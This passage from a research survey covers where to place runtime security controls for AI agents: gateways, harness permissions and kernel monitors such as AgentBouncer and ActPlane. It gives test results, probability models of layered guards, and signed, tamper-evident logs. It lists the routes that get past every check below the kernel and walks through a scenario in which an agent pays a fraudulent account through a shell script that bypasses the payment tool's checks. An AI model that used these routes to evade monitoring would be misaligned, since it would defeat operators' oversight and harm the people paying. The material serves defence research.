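| The same, with direct outgoing connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
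| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The plain gateway checks only HTTP tool calls. Controls inside the harness also check calls to local tool servers, tools that work in memory, and commands that finish during the call. A control in the kernel can check everything except tools that work in memory, which make no requests to the operating system, though it can check a scheduled job only if the job eventually triggers an event that the control monitors.

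Five routes bypass a check placed anywhere below the kernel: operations a tool performs directly, connections through a local helper, scheduled jobs, background processes, and requests from a tool server back to the harness.

Two entries in the derivation are doubtful. The paper gives Claude Code's file-editing tools as its example of a direct operation and counts them as bypassing harness permissions. But Claude Code's manual mode prompts the user before most file edits, so a permission system can evidently check the request, even if it doesn't observe the file operation itself. The derivation also seems inconsistent about nested calls, which it treats as conditional for a gateway alone but as bypassed when harness permissions are added to the same gateway.

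Most of the systems in earlier sections work inside the harness. Toyoda and colleagues place Claude Code's permission modes there, along with FIDES, CaMeL and FORGE. FIDES stops every attack on AgentDojo, but because it works inside the harness, that result applies only to actions the agent takes through tool calls. The largest group among the deployed systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified was gateways, which cover even fewer routes.

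### What the kernel can and cannot see

The kernel position covers the most routes but has the least information about each action. Suppose an agent reads a report. A gateway receives the tool name, `read_file`, and the file's path. A permission system in the harness also has the context of the session. A kernel monitor records that a process, started by another process, opened the file at that path. The record doesn't show which tool or session was responsible or why the agent opened the file. The monitor also records the same kind of event for every other program on the computer.

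Network traffic is even less informative. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to a numerical address, usually with encrypted contents.

AgentBouncer, their monitor for coding agents, supplies the missing context. Before each tool call, the harness sends it the user's task, the call and the agent's stated reason. The kernel then holds each relevant system call (a program's request to the operating system) until AgentBouncer allows or denies it. A list of 60 permitted patterns and a cache of earlier decisions settle nearly all of these system calls. A language model decides the rest, based on whether the operation is safe and needed for the task. A proxy decrypts web requests so the model can read their addresses and contents.

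The list and the cache make this practical. An average task produced 28,167 requests, and the language model had to judge only about eight of them. Sending every request to the model would have taken more than 25 hours. Even with the list and the cache, the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60.

In tests with 340 attacks, the attack success rate fell from 99.41% to 10.59%. One attack used a tool that checked a software patch, as advertised, but also deleted a system file containing group passwords. The tool call looked harmless. Drift, a defence that examines the agent's plan and tool calls, missed every attack that used a malicious tool. Llama Guard blocked most of these attacks when it screened each call, but it also blocked about 70% of harmless calls.

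Another monitor, AgentSentinel, observed system events but reacted only after they happened. In 24 attacks, it killed the process too late to prevent any of the damage. It also couldn't read the address or contents of web requests, and it classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer.

AgentBouncer's remaining failures mostly involved ambiguous operations, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. AgentBouncer also doesn't show the language model what a program writes to a file. Five of the 20 attacks that added malicious code to a shell's startup file succeeded.

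### Fixed rules in the kernel

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from StepGuard's) describes a kernel control that decides without a language model. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel at chosen events, such as starting a process or opening a file. These programs attach at points called hooks. A rule can block an operation before it happens, kill the process afterwards, or only notify the agent.

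ActPlane also labels processes and files and passes the labels on, much as FIDES does with values. A process that reads a file of secret keys acquires that file's label, and a rule can then stop it from connecting to the internet. Rules can also depend on the order of events. For example, one rule kills an attempt to commit code unless the tests have succeeded since the last edit.

Agents can write some of these rules themselves, because they know which command "run the tests" refers to in a particular project. They can add restrictions while running, but they can't weaken rules that were loaded before they started.

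Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 recorded coding sessions, of which 114 broke a rule. It detected 77.2% of the violations, while three controls that work on prompts or tool calls detected 34% to 40%. Most of the difference came from sessions where the forbidden step happened inside a script or behind a harmless-looking command. ActPlane also intervened in 18 of the 76 sessions that broke no rule, compared with 24 to 28 for the other three controls.

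As in the tests of TS-Flow, explaining a refusal made a large difference. The agent complied after 97.7% of detections when it got an explanation, compared with 31.4% when it got only a generic error.

ActPlane's guarantee covers only events that reach a configured hook. ActPlane increased running time by 1.9% to 8.4%, and in a separate test on 361 workplace tasks, it prevented 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes. Some of the 28 misses were changes inside another service, such as a database update, that never reached a hook. The hooks would also miss a transfer made inside a bank's systems.

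### Testing the placements

Toyoda and colleagues tested their derived results by running real controls on 15 fixed actions. These actions covered only four of the 15 routes: HTTP tool calls, tool calls through local pipes, direct operations and direct network connections. The framework fed predetermined decisions to the harness instead of using a language model, so every run attempted the same actions.

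1. The framework starts the harness, the control and Tracee, a separate sensor that records kernel events.
2. It requests one action that the policy must refuse. The run continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. Without this step, a control that had not finished starting would look as if the actions had bypassed it.
3. It replays the 15 actions.
4. It compares the control's log with the kernel events. The log counts only as a claim. If it reports a refusal but the kernel events show that the action happened, the framework reports the failure.

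An action counts as bypassing the check if it appears in the kernel events but has no decision in the log. This comparison is the main improvement on a vendor's own description of its product, because the evidence comes from a sensor the product doesn't control.

The gateway tests used Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and the open-source agentgateway. The harness tests used the permission system and policy engine of Pi, a coding agent, and the kernel tests used ActPlane. The test results matched the derived results for the action types tested, except that ActPlane checked less than a kernel-level control could in principle.

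| Actions | Controls inside the harness | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tool calls | All checked | All bypassed |
| 2 direct network connections | Both bypassed | 1 checked, 1 bypassed |
| 6 file writes, process starts and accesses to credentials | All bypassed | All checked |

ActPlane checked 7 of the 15 actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed all seven tool calls because none of its hooks covered them. The derived figure of 13 routes is therefore an upper limit for the position, and a given product may cover fewer. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions the paper mentions.

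The harness controls missed the process starts, although according to the derived results they check started commands. The test tools probably started the processes directly, since started commands were not among the four routes tested.

Repeating the plain gateway test with OpenClaw, a harness developed independently of Pi, gave the same counts. This supports the view that the check's placement, not the harness, determines coverage. The results for the other 11 routes still come from analysis alone. An action counted as "checked" may still have received the wrong verdict.

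### Why more controls may not help

Toyoda and colleagues combined Pi's permission system with a gateway, but this did not close these gaps. The controls had more information about the tool calls, but the other eight actions still took effect without any policy decision. The researchers conclude that combining controls below the kernel adds detail about the actions already checked but does not extend the checks to other actions.

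That is slightly too strong, since a filter on outgoing connections would at least prevent direct network access. But five routes bypass all of the lower placements, so combining those placements would not check them. Adding a kernel control would help. In the table above, the harness controls and ActPlane checked entirely different actions, and together they would have checked 14 of 15. Toyoda and colleagues recommend such a combination but did not test it.

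Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*, propose a way to calculate how safe a combination is. Their design has three layers, each with its own certificate:

- The user layer checks that the plan matches the user's intent and the organisation's policies.
- The operational layer checks that current conditions are ones in which the agent is certified to act.
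- The functional layer keeps each action within safe limits while the agent carries it out.

Their example is a care robot. One layer would check the instructions, another the state of the building, and a third the force of the robot's arm. They argue that no single layer can do all three jobs because the information each one needs becomes available at different times.

If $U$, $O$ and $F$ mean that each layer's guarantee holds, the chain rule of probability gives

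$$P(\text{safe}) = P(U)\,P(O \mid U)\,P(F \mid U, O)$$

The second factor is the probability that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does. Suppose each guarantee, taken separately, holds in 95% of runs. If failures are independent, all three hold in $0.95^3$, or about 85.7%, of runs. If we don't know how the failures overlap, all three hold in at least $3 \times 0.95 - 2 = 85\%$ and at most 95% of runs.

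The chain rule still holds when failures are correlated, but multiplying the three separate rates no longer gives the right answer. If one language model runs several layers, the same confusing input may cause all of them to fail. In this calculation, overlapping failures raise the overall figure. If all three layers fail in the same 5% of runs, the other 95% are safe, so assuming independence gives an estimate that is too low.

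The opposite holds for redundant checks, where either of two guards can stop the same harmful action. Here the system fails only if both miss it:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)$$

If two guards each miss 10% of fraudulent payments and their errors are independent, 1% of those payments get past both. If they miss the same payments, 10% get through and the second guard adds nothing. SelfDefend showed a milder form of this overlap when GPT-4 guarded GPT-4.

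The conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. Bensalem and colleagues note that each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones, so standard statistical methods for independent samples don't apply directly. A company would also have to measure the rates again whenever it changed the model. The proposal is an argument for a research programme, and the numbers in its example are illustrative estimates.

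For the monitors in this report, coverage also has to enter the calculation. If a share $c$ of harmful actions reaches the checks and the checks miss a share $m$ of those, the share that gets through is

$$(1-c) + c\,m$$

If 80% of harmful actions reach the guard ($c = 0.8$) and it misses 10% of those ($m = 0.1$), 28% of harmful actions go undetected. Adding a second, fully independent guard that lowers $m$ to 0.01 reduces this only to 20.8%, because a fifth of the harmful actions never reach either guard. An attacker who knows which routes are unchecked could make $c$ much smaller.

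### Signed requests and tamper-evident logs

Signatures and protected logs instead address whether anyone has forged or altered a record. *Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution for Verifiable MCP and LLM* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) adds both to tool calls. The system puts each request into a manifest with the user's parameters, the model's inputs and a timestamp, then computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the manifest. If the request satisfies fixed rules, the system signs the hash with a secret key, and the signature must pass verification before the tool runs.

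The system then adds the manifest to a log in which every new fingerprint depends on the previous one:

$$R_{t+1} = H(R_t \,\|\, H(M_{t+1}))$$

Here $M_{t+1}$ is the new manifest, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values. If someone later changes account B to account A in the third entry, the third fingerprint and all later ones change. An auditor who kept a copy of a later fingerprint would find the mismatch.

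A valid signature shows that the holder of the key issued this exact request, but not that the request was right. If the rules allow `pay(B, 480)`, the system will sign and log it even if the payment is fraudulent. The guarantees also assume that nobody has stolen the key. The test results are hard to interpret because Jamshidi and colleagues claim near-perfect acceptance of valid requests but also report an average verification success rate of 80%.

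Even an intact log of tool calls can still omit the cause of a failure. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) record every point where the harness moves information, including when it shortens a conversation, writes to memory or restores an earlier state. They tested this on 240 runs, half of them with planted faults. A log of tool calls alone detected 16.7% of the faulty runs, while the full records detected 98.3%, with no false alarms in either case.

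The team built both the faults and the records designed to reveal them, so the 98.3% is probably optimistic. But the comparison shows that tool calls reveal little about faults such as the loss of a user's restriction during compaction. Recording was fast, at a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds per event.

Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that actions through unlogged channels remain an open problem. Their threat model also excludes an operator who can rewrite the whole store, because such an operator could recompute every fingerprint. Keeping copies of the fingerprints with an outside party would make such a rewrite detectable.

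### The invoice

With only its original three tools, the payment agent has to use `pay` to send money. Suppose the company also gives it a shell for processing spreadsheets. The agent then uses the shell to run a script that connects directly to the bank and sends 480 euros to account B.

There is no call to `pay`, so Agenra's account rule and the provenance label have nothing to check. A permission system in the harness can inspect the command that starts the script, but the command may contain neither the account nor the amount. A gateway for tool servers receives nothing to inspect.

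A kernel monitor can detect the connection to the bank, but it can't distinguish account A from account B in encrypted traffic. That distinction is unnecessary if the `pay` tool runs on a different computer, because an operator could then forbid every process that the agent starts from connecting to the bank. A network filter could enforce the same restriction without examining processes.

AgentBouncer's proxy could reveal the account number to its language model. But AgentBouncer withholds tool results from that model, so the model couldn't compare the number with the register entry. The model might still deny the request because a script has no obvious need to contact the bank.

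If a model made a payment through a shell command, a signed log of tool calls would show the command but not the payment. Evidence of the transfer would have to come from the bank, as with the received record in Dong and colleagues' scheme.

The company could also keep its bank credentials where only the `pay` tool can use them. The script might then reach the bank but couldn't authorise a transfer, so any payment would have to go through `pay(account, amount)`, where a monitor can check the account.
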